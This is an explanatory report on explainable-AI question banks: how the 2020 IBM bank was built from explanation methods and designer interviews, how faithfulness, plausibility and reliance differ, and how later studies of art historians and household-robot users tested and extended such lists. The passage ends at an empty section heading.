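# Question banks for explainable AI: building them, answering them and judging the answers

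## What a question bank is and what its answers could show

Explainable AI is the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who work with them or are affected by their results. A question bank is a sorted list of standard questions that people may ask to understand an AI system, such as "Why this output?" or "What data did it learn from?" Designers use the list to find out what a product's users need to know, and engineers use it to pick methods that can supply the answers. The best-known example comes from *Questioning the AI*, by the IBM researchers Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020). Others have since tested and extended their list, which this report calls "the 2020 bank".

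A loan application shows why someone would want a question bank. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a lender that takes advice from an AI system. The lender has records of past applicants and their outcomes, called the training data. A learning algorithm uses these records to produce a model, a mathematical function that takes in facts about a new applicant and returns a verdict. Each fact, such as income or credit history, is called a feature, and the verdict is called a prediction. The field uses "prediction" for any output on a single case, even a score or recommendation that forecasts nothing.

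Suppose the model advises against lending to an applicant called Bob, and the lender refuses him. Bob wants to know the main reasons and what he could change to get a different result. The loan officer wants to know whether the advice was justified, and Arya and colleagues suggest showing the officer similar earlier applicants who got the same result. An auditor checking that the lender obeys the law has to look at how the model treats everybody, for instance whether sex or race unduly affects its output. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes this check for a regulator looking at hiring. Bob and the officer need a local explanation, which accounts for one prediction, while the auditor needs a global explanation, which accounts for the whole model.

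*AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes IBM's demonstration of its explanation software, which sorts these needs by role. The visitor chooses to be a data scientist, a loan officer or a customer, and gets a method suited to that role. This works up to a point, but people do not keep to their roles. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews in which Hoffman and colleagues found people taking up the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles that were not theirs. A loan officer who hears a complaint about discrimination, for instance, might start asking an auditor's questions. A list sorted by question can still help the officer then, unlike one sorted by job title.

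How people get an answer depends on the model. Most people can directly read a small decision tree, which is a chart of yes-or-no tests leading to a verdict. Many models are too complex to read this way, so developers run a separate procedure after training to produce an account of the model, called a post-hoc explanation. One such procedure fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one and that people can read instead. Any post-hoc explanation is separate from the model it describes, so it may not match what the model does.

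### Explanations as answers

Question banks rest on the philosophical idea that an explanation is an answer to a question. Liao, citing the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger in slides also titled *Questioning the AI*, concluded that how effective an explanation is depends on the question. For example, "Income counted for more than any other feature" is a decent answer to someone who asks what the model weighs, but it is nearly useless to Bob if he asked what to change and cannot earn more.

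Bromberger had a precise theory of what counts as a correct answer to "Why?", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Questions* sets out. A person who asks "Why is it the case that *p*?" presupposes *p*; if *p* is false, no answer is correct. Behind the question stands a rule with exceptions. No gas expands, for example, unless its temperature rises at constant pressure, or one of a few other conditions holds. In symbols, such a law has the form

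∀x (Fx → (Ex ↔ (A₁x ∨ … ∨ Aₙx))),

where F is being a gas, E is expanding, and the A's are the exceptional conditions. The correct answer to "Why did this gas expand?" is whichever A was true of it. That the sample was a gas is no part of the answer, because it was equally a reason to expect no expansion. In the same way, "Bob applied for a loan" does not explain the refusal, although there could have been no refusal without it.

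Bromberger's theory allows some bad answers. Paul Teller pointed out that, by its criteria, one could explain why a pole is 40 feet high by saying that a 50-foot wire stretched from its top would reach the ground 30 feet from its base. This is true but has nothing to do with how the pole came to be that height. An account of an AI model can likewise state a real regularity in the model's outputs that played no part in producing them.

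In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller (not the Miller of the 2020 bank) surveyed research on how people explain things to one another. He singled out contrast as perhaps the most important point for AI. People usually want to know why P happened rather than Q, though they often leave Q unspoken. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls P the fact and Q, which did not happen, the foil. For Lipton, a good answer must name a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) also adopts this condition.

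Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods. If a person asks why it labelled a picture a spider rather than a beetle, the answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. The answer doesn't need to mention eyes or wings. If the person then asks why the program did not say "octopus", the eight legs don't explain the choice, since an octopus has eight arms. The right reply is that the program only classifies arthropods.

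Bob's "Why?" could have several foils. He may be asking why the lender refused him rather than approved him, in which case he needs to know what in his file led to the refusal. He may be asking why a neighbour on the same salary got a loan and he didn't, in which case the answer lies in some difference between the two files. Or he may be asking why the lender refused him now after approving him last year, in which case something has changed since, possibly the model. Most explanation software isn't told which foil the person means. Liao and colleagues note that the outcome a person has in mind is often not available to the model.

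Some philosophers doubt that all why-questions have a foil. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber reject the idea because someone who asks out of curiosity may want the unbroken chain of causes, with no alternative in mind. Ruben, whom *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites, also has doubts, and thinks that older theories could handle contrast anyway. It is therefore safer to say that why-questions usually have a foil. The dispute hardly matters for loan refusals, because a refused applicant was nearly always hoping for a different outcome.

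People may leave out the kind of reason they want as well as the foil. Bas van Fraassen's theory, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats a why-question as a triple ⟨P, X, R⟩. P is the fact. X is the contrast class, the set containing P and its alternatives, of which only P is true. R is the relation that makes something relevant as an answer, and it varies with the kind of reason the person wants, such as a cause, a justification or a purpose. Bob may want the cause, meaning whatever in his file led the model to its verdict, or a justification, meaning grounds for thinking the verdict sound. Miller also distinguishes the two, since a justification need not describe how the decision was actually made. Software that gives a justification to someone who asked for the cause has answered a different question, and the person may well not notice.

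### Three claims that one answer may have to support

Suppose the software tells Bob that the model advised refusal mainly because of his income. People may want to conclude that this answer is true of the model, that it helps people rely on the model appropriately, or that it makes the system transparent. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

The answer is true of the model if Bob's income drove the output. Researchers call this faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Low income is a plausible reason for refusing a loan, and it would be just as plausible if the model had used Bob's postcode instead. Asking the loan officer whether the explanation looks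 right therefore measures only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a person who could judge faithfulness by looking would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

Experiments support judging an explanation's plausibility separately from its fidelity to the model. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) studied explanation-guided learning, in which developers use explanations to steer a model's training. Some training methods raised plausibility more consistently than fidelity. Another could make models more robust against misleading shortcuts in the data while the fidelity of their explanations fell.

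Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies, so it will not match what the model does on some inputs, and Jacovi and Goldberg think it more useful to ask for which tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough. Researchers have not settled how to test this. They cannot observe a model's reasoning process directly, so they use proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because the conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Even a perfectly faithful explanation is no evidence that the decision was good. Bob, for example, could be given a true report that the model based its decision on his postcode. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes the same point about language models, which may give a wrong prediction along with a faithful account of how they reached it.

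Appropriate reliance is the behaviour of following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), which reports an experiment on loan decisions, calls following wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. Trust, by contrast, is an attitude, roughly the belief that a system is competent and dependable. The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire and reliance by recording what participants did, including whether they changed their first decision when the advice contradicted it.

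The difference matters because the people who commission explanations often want more trust. Liao and colleagues observe that product teams tend to worry that users trust a system too little, and see explanations as a way to improve adoption. If the model is poor, more trust leads users to rely on it when they shouldn't. Miller even says that an explainer who wants to win trust might do better to give a less likely but convincing explanation than the likelier one. That would work against a listener who wanted to understand the decision.

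Transparency is the broadest claim. A system is transparent when the people with a stake in it can find out what they need to know about its data, workings, performance and limits. Liao and colleagues take explainability in this broad sense, whereas much technical work confines it to the reasons behind a model's decisions. Even a faithful sentence about Bob's income does not give the auditor enough information to audit the system. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* summarises a scale of transparency for end users that runs from 0, no transparency, to 5, continuous explanation fitted to the user's needs. At level 3 the system can answer "why?" about specific cases, and at level 4 it can answer "what if?". These levels record which kinds of question a system can answer, but not how good the answers are. The scoresheet has a separate item on whether an explanation comes from the model that makes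 the decisions or from a surrogate.

Jacovi and Goldberg invented a case in which an answer supports one of these claims but not the others. A system processes text and explains each output with a heat map, which scores the input words by how much they supposedly mattered. In fact, the map highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the maps that highlight content words more convincing, so they rely on the system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, and their results improve. Judged by users' performance, the explanations help people rely on the system appropriately. But the heat maps do not reflect the system's decisions at all, so users learn nothing from them about how it works. Jacovi and Goldberg admit that the case is extreme, but they argue that any correlation between how plausible the explanations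 look and how often the model is right will improve users' performance in the same way.

### The 2020 bank as an interview aid

Liao and colleagues call their bank "algorithm-informed" because they started with a survey of existing explanation methods and worked back to the questions those methods could answer. They use "explanation method" to mean a general way of explaining a model, which several algorithms may carry out. In an example from Liao's slides, a model has labelled a photograph of a husky as a wolf. The question is "Why wolf?", the method is to show how much each part of the picture contributed to the label, and LIME and SHAP are two algorithms that do this.

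This approach helped designers because each question, such as "Why?" or "What if?", had at least one technique that an engineer could try. But the list also depended on the techniques available at the time, so it could omit a question that users badly wanted answered because nobody had built a method for it. Liao and colleagues looked for such gaps in their interviews, and they do not claim that the list is exhaustive.

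They judged it sufficient for a narrower purpose, as a "study probe", something to show designers in an interview to get them talking about what users need to understand. They also suggest that a product team could go through the question categories, each of which groups questions that seek the same kind of explanation, and decide which ones it has addressed and which should come first. The team could also have users sort the questions as cards. All these uses help a team specify what people need to know, but none of them tests an answer.

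Validating a model is a later use of the question bank, and it needs further tests. If a lender's compliance team ticks off "Why" because the software produced a sentence about Bob's income, the tick shows only that the software gave an answer. To find out whether income affected the model's output, someone has to change the income, run the model again and compare the outputs. To find out whether the sentence helps loan officers, someone has to compare their decisions with and without it, both when the model is right and when it is wrong.

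## Building a bank: the 2020 example

Liao and colleagues started their bank with questions drawn from the technical literature on explanation methods. They then interviewed 20 people who worked on AI products at IBM, most of them designers, and added missing questions that these people had heard from users or expected to hear. Their September 2021 update has 49 questions in nine categories, plus a remainder called "Others". The questions from the literature have methods behind them, but users may never have asked some of them, and there may be no method for answering some of the questions from the interviews.

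### From explanation methods to questions

Earlier surveys sorted explanation methods by whether they explain the whole model or one prediction, how complex the model is, whether they work on any model or only one type, and the stage of development at which an engineer applies them. Liao and colleagues kept only the first of these distinctions. The others matter to the data scientist who runs the method, but not to Bob, who is reading why the lender refused him. Liao and colleagues wanted to sort explanations by the form in which people see them, so they separated explanations that give rules from those that give feature weights, but ignored whether a product presents them in words or as a chart.

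A survey by Guidotti and colleagues came closest to what Liao and colleagues needed. It grouped methods by whether they explain the entire model, explain a single outcome, or show how the output changes when someone changes the case. Liao and colleagues added a fourth group for explaining by example, such as showing a loan officer earlier applicants who resemble the present one. They counted this as a distinct mechanism, and it does differ from the others because the reader has to work out what the cases have in common. After consulting other surveys, they had nine methods in the four groups.

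For the questions, they drew on the work of Brian Lim and Anind Dey, who had studied context-aware applications, which act on what they sense about the user's situation. Lim and Dey used crowdsourcing to collect the questions people asked about such applications in various scenarios, and sorted them into "intelligibility types". These types covered the application's input and output, how it worked (How, Why, Why not, What if and What else), and certainty and control. The core of the 2020 bank therefore goes back to questions that ordinary people asked, though about a different kind of software.

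The questions How, Why, Why not and What if suited machine learning without changes. When Liao and colleagues matched these four to the nine methods, they found two more questions that existing methods could answer. "How to be that" is for someone who wants a different outcome and needs to know what change, usually the smallest possible, would produce it. Someone content with the outcome would ask "How to still be this" to learn how much could change without altering it.

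The difference between these questions and "What if" is easier to see in symbols. Let f be the lender's model and x be Bob's file, so that f(x) is the refusal.

- A person who asks What if already has an altered file x′ in mind and wants to know f(x′).
- A person who asks How to be that has an outcome y in mind, here approval, and wants a file x′ for which f(x′) = y, preferably one close to x.
- A person who asks How to still be this wants the range of files x′ for which f(x′) = f(x).

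All of them are counterfactual questions, which are about a case other than the actual one. Their answers help people find the model's decision boundary, where refusal turns into approval.

Liao and colleagues set out the matching in a table, which in shortened form runs as follows.

| Explanation method | What the person sees | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Global feature importance | The weight of each feature in the model as a whole | How |
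| Decision-tree approximation | A surrogate tree that imitates the model | How, Why, Why not, What if |
| Rule extraction | Surrogate if-then rules that imitate the model | How, Why, Why not, What if |
| Local feature importance | How much each feature of this case contributed to its prediction | Why |
| Local rules or trees | A rule that this case meets and that guarantees its prediction | Why, How to still be this |
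| Feature influence | How the prediction moves as one feature changes | What if, How to be that, How to still be this |
| Contrastive features | Features whose change, absence or presence would alter the prediction | Why, Why not, How to be that |
| Prototypical examples | Similar cases with the same outcome | Why, How to still be this |
| Counterfactual examples | Slightly different cases with another outcome | Why, Why not, How to be that |

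The original table distinguishes the questions a method mainly answers from those it can answer only in some cases. For example, a surrogate tree imitates the whole model, so it mainly answers How. It can also explain why the model refused Bob, but only if it imitates the model accurately for a file like his. Seven of the nine methods answer Why at least in some cases, four answer Why not, and three answer each of the other questions.

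Four more specialists in explainable AI reviewed this table. They were qualified to judge whether a method can answer a question, but their approval is not evidence that users ask that question.

Liao and colleagues then added Input, Output and Performance, three categories outside the table. Their questions cover descriptive facts about a system, in keeping with the researchers' broad view of explainability. For example, a lender can say where its training data came from by checking its records, without running an explanation algorithm. For each of the resulting nine categories, the researchers wrote a leading question and two or three further examples.

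### What people ask in each category

*Information That Matters* (2024) prints all 49 questions in the updated bank. In these questions, "instance" means a single case, such as one loan application. The categories fall into three groups, covering what goes into the system, what comes out of it, and how it gets from one to the other.

The Input category contains questions about the training data, such as "What kind of data does the system learn from?" and "What are the limitations/biases of the data?" The name is slightly misleading, because the questions are not about the facts in Bob's file. A person who asks them usually wants to know whether the model has learned from cases like the one at hand. For example, a loan officer with a self-employed applicant might ask how much of the training data came from self-employed people.

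Two categories, Output and Performance, cover the system's results. Output includes the questions "What does the system output mean?" and "How can I best utilize the output of the system?" A loan officer who sees a score of 0.7 may not know whether it is a probability of repayment or a rank among applicants, or what the lender expects officers to do with it. Performance includes "How often does the system make mistakes?" and "What kind of mistakes is the system likely to make?" An overall error rate helps a manager decide whether to buy the system, but an officer deciding whether to overrule it on one application needs to know which kinds of application it gets wrong.

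The remaining six categories are about the model's reasoning. The "How" category is the global one and the largest of the six, with ten questions in the updated bank. Its questions range from "What is the system's overall logic?" to whether the model uses a particular feature, which an auditor might ask when checking for the use of sex or race.

The Why category covers questions about a single case, such as "Why/how is this instance given this prediction?" The Why not category adds an outcome that did not happen, as in "Why is this instance predicted P instead of Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the foil. People often leave the foil unspoken, so the same question can fall into either category, depending only on whether the person has said what they expected. The Why not category also includes a question comparing two cases, "Why are [instance A and B] given different predictions?", which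 Bob is asking when he brings up his neighbour.

The counterfactual categories cover questions about altered versions of the actual case. A loan officer could ask a *What if* question, such as what the system would predict if Bob borrowed half as much. Bob's *How to be that* question is "How should this instance change to get a different prediction?" An applicant who has already been approved might ask a *How to still be this* question, such as how much more debt she could take on without losing approval.

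The "Others" category has five questions, all from the interviews. Four are about how the system will change over time, how to improve it, what a technical term means, and what results other people have had with it. The fifth is a follow-up, "Why using or not using this feature/rule/data?", and it differs in kind from the questions in the Why category. If Bob learns that the model used his postcode and asks why, he wants the lender's justification for including postcodes, which no analysis of the model's calculations will supply.

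### The interviews

Liao and colleagues' informants came from several of IBM's product lines. Five worked on decision support for businesses, five on medical tools, and three on tools for training or customizing AI models. One each came from human resources, enterprise social software, natural-resource analysis and a customer-service chatbot, and three led design teams across several areas. Most were designers or user researchers, but the group also included a data scientist and a project manager.

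Liao and colleagues counted 16 products. Eleven (68.8%) already gave users some description of the data or the algorithm, but only six (37.5%) explained individual decisions. Most informants were therefore reporting what users wanted to know about products that did not yet explain individual decisions.

Each interview took 45 to 60 minutes by video. The informant picked a product whose users needed to understand the AI, described it, and listed as many questions as possible that those users would ask. The researchers showed the informant cards with the questions from the literature round only after this. The informant went through the cards one by one, saying whether users had asked such questions and, if not, whether and when they might. If time allowed, the informant also sorted the cards by how urgently the product should address them.

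Asking informants for questions before showing them the cards was sensible, because they might otherwise have repeated the cards. But the two lists were still not completely separate. The researchers also collected user questions from the rest of the interview, including the part after the cards appeared, and the cards may have influenced some of these.

After a pilot, the researchers merged some cards to save time. They put "Why" and "Why not" on one card, and "What if", "How to be that" and "How to still be this" on another. This left six cards, plus a blank one for anything missing. The rankings therefore cannot separate "Why" from "Why not", or one counterfactual question from another.

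### What the bank covered

From about 1,000 minutes of recordings, the researchers extracted 607 passages about explainability and identified 170 user questions. One researcher did the coding and discussed it often with the others. Of the 170 questions, 124 fell into one of the nine categories and 46 did not. The researchers set aside 22 of those 46 because they did not generalize to other AI products. One of these was "what is the summary of the article?", which is a request to the product, not a question about how it works. The researchers condensed the remaining 24 into the five questions in "Others".

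Liao and colleagues give these counts without turning them into a rate. There are two ways to do it:

124 / 170 = 73%

124 / (170 − 22) = 124 / 148 = 84%

The lower figure is the share of all the questions users reportedly asked that fit the nine categories. The higher figure excludes questions a general bank shouldn't be expected to cover, which is fairer to the bank but depends on the researchers' judgment about what generalizes. They describe making that judgment only for the questions the bank had missed. Excluding, say, ten of the covered questions as too specific would have made little difference, since the rate would have been 114 out of 138, or 83%.

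The definition of "covered" makes a bigger difference. A question counted as covered if it fit a category, even when the original list had nothing like it. For instance, questions about the size of the training sample counted as covered by Input, although the researchers had to add a question on sample size to the list. Coverage by individual question must have been lower than 73%, but the published counts don't show how much lower. Coverage by category is the right measure for a team that wants headings for sorting what users say, but a team that reads out the listed questions and ticks them off would need the figure for individual questions.

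The bank covers all 148 generalizable questions once "Others" is included, but only because the researchers wrote "Others" to fit them. Testing the extended bank's coverage would require questions that weren't used to build it.

The 170 questions also came secondhand, from 20 practitioners who reported what they remembered users asking or thought users would ask. Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* that the interviews drew on the practitioners' past experience and did not involve anyone directly using a system. A designer may well remember the questions that caused trouble for the product and forget the small ones that users settled for themselves. Nobody spoke for people like Bob, who never touches the lender's software, because a designer asked about its users would be thinking of the loan officer.

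Liao and colleagues also say that, because they worked through designers, they cannot claim a complete analysis of what users need. The 73% is best read as the rate of agreement between a list made from the technical literature and IBM designers' view of their users. That rate is useful for a tool meant to help designers talk to engineers, but it doesn't estimate the share of real users' questions that the bank would cover, which could be higher or lower than 73%.

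### What informants said about each kind of question

Informants often put the card for Why and Why not at the top, and these questions came up for every product. One informant said that users mostly asked how the system had reached an answer when the answer was unexpected. Their foil was the result they had expected, so they wanted an answer to Why not.

The available tools mostly answered Why questions. Several informants who worked with text said that their products highlighted the keywords behind a prediction, but one complained that this could not explain an error and even made it look stranger. Another informant, who worked on a tool for managing sales stock, said that LIME, the feature-scoring algorithm mentioned earlier, could show that an item would not sell because it was boot cut, but not whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

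That last complaint is really a What if question, yet informants rarely mentioned such questions. Across all the interviews, only three of the 170 user questions, under 2%, belonged to the counterfactual categories, which cover how a different case would have turned out. Informants did not rank the card high either. This apparent lack of interest may reflect unfamiliarity, since few commercial products offered such explanations at the time. Liao and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people's demands change once they know a type of explanation exists.

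When shown the card, the informants also quickly thought of uses: supply-chain managers could try out scenarios and compare costs, chatbot users could learn how to phrase a request, and people training a model could find faults in their data. These are designers' guesses about what would be useful, so they are weaker evidence than reports of what users did ask. They still make the low count a poor reason for dropping the category, especially in lending, where a refused applicant's most pressing question is often what to change.

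Performance came out surprisingly low. Informants repeatedly ranked it at the bottom, especially for users without a background in AI and for less critical decisions. They gave several reasons:

- Lay users find a figure such as accuracy hard to interpret.
- A model may do worse on a customer's data than it did on the test data, so the published figure can mislead.
- Small differences in accuracy do not change what people do, since they have to check the output anyway.

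They were just as dismissive of confidence scores, the system's estimate of how likely it is to be right on a given case. One informant called a score of 67% stupid and hard to use, because nobody talks like that about their own certainty.

Users still need information about errors. The loan officer cannot follow good advice and reject bad advice without some idea of when the model goes wrong. Informants objected to the form of the answer. They wanted performance explained in terms of what to do about it, as in "Is the system's performance good enough for...". They also wanted users to know which errors the developers had chosen to tolerate, which a single accuracy figure would not show. An informant on a medical product explained that doctors will accept many false alarms because missing a tumour is much worse.

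Questions about Output were frequent, though research on algorithms tends to neglect them. The most common were about how to make the best use of the output. One informant, who worked on a tool for clinical decisions, said that doctors disliked explanations of the system's rationale because they came across as "take it or leave it". The informant argued that doctors know how to choose a treatment and need help with everything around that choice. Users asked Input questions, which concern the training data, mainly to judge whether to adopt the system. They most wanted to know about its gaps, such as missing data, small samples and groups of people it left out. According to one informant, questions about data and output come up early on but seldom in daily work.

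For How questions, the trouble was the level of detail. The usual methods for answering them describe the model's logic at length, as ranked features, trees or rules, but many of the reported questions asked only for the top features or whether the model used a certain one. One informant thought it would be enough to tell users that the system matched keywords. Another could not imagine a busy doctor stopping to read about the AI, but thought doctors would want some confirmation of how it makes decisions. People who worked in quality control, or who could adjust the model or the company's data collection, wanted more detail.

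The products varied too much for an average ranking to mean much. Informants said they ranked a card high or low because of the user's motive, the stage of using the system when the question arises, the kind of data or algorithm, the decision at stake, or the user's knowledge and role. Liao and colleagues present these as factors for a design team to consider, and draw no conclusion about how each one changes people's needs.

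### The case for and against starting from algorithms

A list tied to algorithms appealed to the informants because, by their own accounts, they wanted to make products explainable but often lacked the technical knowledge to match what users needed with what was feasible. Their teams were also reluctant to spend time on explainability as a release date approached. A designer who tells a data scientist only that users want more transparency gives little guidance. If the designer reports that users are asking "How to be that", the two can use the table to identify contrastive features as a suitable explanation and start comparing algorithms.

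There is a drawback, which Shen and Huang (2021) measured for one field in *Explaining the Road Not Taken*. They collected 218 papers, published between 2015 and 2020, on explaining systems that process language, and sorted them into 12 forms of explanation, such as highlighted words, rules or examples. For each question in the bank, they noted which forms researchers had used to answer something similar, and added up the share of papers using those forms. Their version of the bank had 43 questions, because it listed only four under How.

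Forms that can answer "Why is this instance given this prediction?" accounted for about 75% of the papers. Those that can answer "Why is the instance predicted P instead of Q?" accounted for under 1%, or three papers, even though the 2020 table lists four methods for Why not questions. The table gives a candidate method for each question, but that method may exist for tabular data, say, while hardly anyone has built it for text. The informants who worked with text and could not explain their systems' errors had run into this gap.

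Shen and Huang also found ten questions that none of the forms addressed well, mostly about a system's limits, its usefulness and what it can do. At least six of the ten had entered the bank through the interviews, including those about the biases of the data, the scope of the system's capability, how other components use its output, and how the system will change. If Liao and colleagues had stopped after the first round, the bank would have lacked most of the questions that researchers were failing to answer, and the field would have looked better than it was.

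These figures cover research only up to 2020, and Shen and Huang note that work on counterfactual explanations for language was already picking up. They also counted a question as served if a form had ever answered something like it, so the figures don't measure how good the answers were. Another eight questions needed no explanation method, because a developer could answer them from basic facts about the system, such as the source of its data.

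Sipos and colleagues object to the approach on principle. Liao and colleagues had noted that existing usability guidelines for AI were relevant to explainability but didn't explain how to meet them in practice. Sipos and colleagues take this to be why the bank left usability needs out, and they argue that designers should recognize a need whether or not anyone can satisfy it. This seems right for a list of what people want to know. If a bank omits the questions that nobody can answer yet, a team may address every item and never learn what its users still do not understand.

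A list made only from users' questions would also have gaps, because people rarely ask for an explanation they do not know they could have. For example, Lim and Dey's crowdsourced types had no equivalent of the counterfactual category How to be that, which Liao and colleagues added after looking at the algorithms. Lim and Dey's types did include control, which Liao and colleagues had not carried over as a category, and questions about how to change the system then came up in the interviews. Each source supplied something the other lacked, which is a good reason to use both and to mark where each question came from. The published bank puts an asterisk beside each question from the interviews.

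Liao and colleagues listed other limits of their study besides its reliance on designers. All the informants worked for one company, and other companies may design differently. The products mostly supported high-stakes tasks, where people may need explanations more and the technology may be more advanced. The list of methods was already incomplete when they wrote it, the field was moving fast, and they expected demand to shift as explanation tools became easier to get. They therefore called the bank a starting point, invited practitioners to revise and expand it, and suggested collecting questions directly from people who use different kinds of AI system.

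## Testing a bank on users and extending it

To find what a question bank misses, researchers watch people use an AI system and try to match each question to an entry in the bank, a step called "coding". They set aside the questions that match no entry, and when the same need recurs among these, they add an entry for it, with a definition. At least two people should code the same material separately, because a gap that only one of them sees may come from how that person reads the existing entries.

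Suppose a loan officer overrules the model's advice and asks, "Does it learn from this?" One coder might file this under the 2020 bank's question about how the system will change over time. Another might call it new, since the officer is asking about the effect of her own actions. Both readings are reasonable, so the coders have to agree on what the existing question covers before they can say the bank is missing one.

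### Art historians and an image search tool

Sipos and colleagues tested the 2020 bank in this way with 12 art historians, who used a tool called imgs.ai to search museum collections for similar images. Users can choose the embedding, a compressed description that the computer compares instead of the image itself, and how to measure the similarity between two descriptions. Each art historian spent about 25 minutes on a search from their own research, thinking aloud. The researchers didn't ask what needed explaining, so any questions arose from the task. They also transcribed relevant on-screen actions that participants didn't put into words.

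Three of the researchers first agreed on a working definition of every question in the bank. They decided, for example, that "What is the source of the data?" covered the training data but not the pictures a user could select. They then coded the 12 sessions in four rounds. In each round they worked separately, met to go through every code until they agreed, and refined the definitions for the next round. They added a question only if it expressed a need that no existing entry covered. At the end they dropped any new questions that made sense only for this tool.

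They coded against a list of 49 questions, but the list in a 2021 paper by Liao and colleagues on question-driven design has 50, so anyone comparing studies should check which list each one used.

Eleven new questions survived.

| Category | What the new questions ask |
|---|---|
| User interface (new) | What the system lets the user do; what a particular button or control does |
| How | How a setting that the user can change affects the system |
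| What if | What the system would predict if the user changed that setting |
| Output | Where the items shown come from; what range they cover; how many there can be; why the system showed certain items before the user did anything |
| Others | How past updates have affected the system; whether it learns from this user's actions; who is responsible for it |

The count of 11 additions is a poor measure of how much the bank had missed, because it depends on how finely one divides the questions. Sipos and colleagues describe two of the additions, on updates and on learning from the user, as more specific versions of an existing question. The four Output questions suit systems that retrieve or recommend things. A question about an item's museum of origin, for example, doesn't apply to a lender's risk score. The question of who is responsible applies more widely. Participants asked it often, and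 a refused applicant like Bob would have good reason to ask it too.

The researchers also had trouble telling the existing questions apart. They often matched the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?", so a team using the bank as a checklist could tick two questions for one sentence about the model's logic. Phrases such as "top rules" needed explaining, and "parameters" could mean either the settings a developer fixes before training or the ones a user can change. Sipos and colleagues therefore wrote definitions and examples for all the questions, old and new, but had not yet tested whether outsiders understood them. They advise teams to agree on what each question means for their own system before using the list.

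### Questions for household robots

Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, built a new list from questions that people wrote themselves. They recruited 100 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person watched four or five short videos of robots doing housework and read two reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. After each video or report, they wrote two questions about what they had just seen or read and two about the robot's task and behaviour more generally. They also rated how important it was for a robot to be able to answer each question.

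The researchers collected 2,037 questions and dropped 144, most of which were really commands, such as "Could you clean the fridge?" One researcher sorted the remaining 1,893 into 12 categories and 70 subcategories, without fixing any categories in advance.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the task | 21.4% | "What kind of ingredients did you put in the salad?" |
| Abilities | 12.6% | "Can you do that faster?" |
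| Assessment of the task | 10.7% | "Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat?" |
| Why | 9.8% | "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" |
| State of the environment | 8.1% | "What items do we have to make a meal?" |
| Time | 6.5% | "How long did it take you to tidy the room?" |
| How did you know | 6.4% | "How does the robot know when the food is ready to be served?" |
| Mental state | 6.2% | "Did you enjoy the task?" |
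| Potential issues | 6.1% | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" |
| How did you decide | 5.4% | "How did you pick the lunchbox items?" |
| Future actions | 4.3% | "Will you dry the dishes after washing them?" |
| Technical details | 2.7% | "How do you see the objects around you?" |

The largest category doesn't clearly fit anywhere in the 2020 bank, which suits systems that return an output for each case. A loan officer can see the model's output, but someone coming home from work can't see what the robot did while they were out.

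To check the sorting, a second person coded 96 of the questions, eight from each category, and agreed with the first on 79% of them. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the coders achieved:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Since the sample was spread evenly over 12 categories, a second coder who picked categories without reading the questions would have matched the first about one time in 12, or 8%. This gives

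κ = (0.79 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08) = 0.77.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. By a common convention, 0.77 is "substantial".

The figure shows that a second person could apply the codebook fairly consistently. It doesn't show that these are the best 12 categories, and Wachowiak and colleagues acknowledge that another annotator might have divided the questions differently. Some disagreements couldn't be resolved because the question was ambiguous. For example, "Are you able to tell me if we're low on forks" could be about the robot's abilities or about the forks. The researchers suggest that future studies ask people for an example of an answer that would satisfy them, which would settle many such cases.

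Why-questions made up less than a tenth of the total, although explainable robotics has concentrated on them. They also had the second-lowest average importance rating, at 3.58 out of 5, with only questions about the robot's mental state lower at 3.53. Questions about potential issues, which cover what the robot would do if something went wrong and how it makes sure it acts correctly, were rated highest at 4.01. The averages come from a statistical model that allows for some people rating higher than others and for differences between the scenarios.

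The ranking is weaker evidence against why-questions than it looks. No category averaged below 3.5, and the gap between Potential issues and Why was less than half a point. Participants also rated only the questions they had written themselves, so the scores show how much people cared about questions they had already thought of. The scenarios probably affected the results too, because people tend to ask why when something surprises them, as the designers in the 2020 interviews had reported, and most of these robots did their jobs without trouble. Only a few of the written reports mentioned a failure, such as a broken plate. Wachowiak and colleagues want future studies to include videos of robots making errors, which might well produce more why-questions.

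The way people learned about the robot's work affected what they asked. Questions about the details of the task made up 36% of those prompted by written reports but only 16% of those prompted by videos, which had already shown the details. The 76 people with little experience of robots asked more about what the robot had done and the state of the house, while the other 24 asked more about potential issues and how the robot made decisions. A developer who sets priorities by the overall percentages would therefore be planning for this particular mix of people and scenarios.

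### Code generators, a bird app and a chatbot

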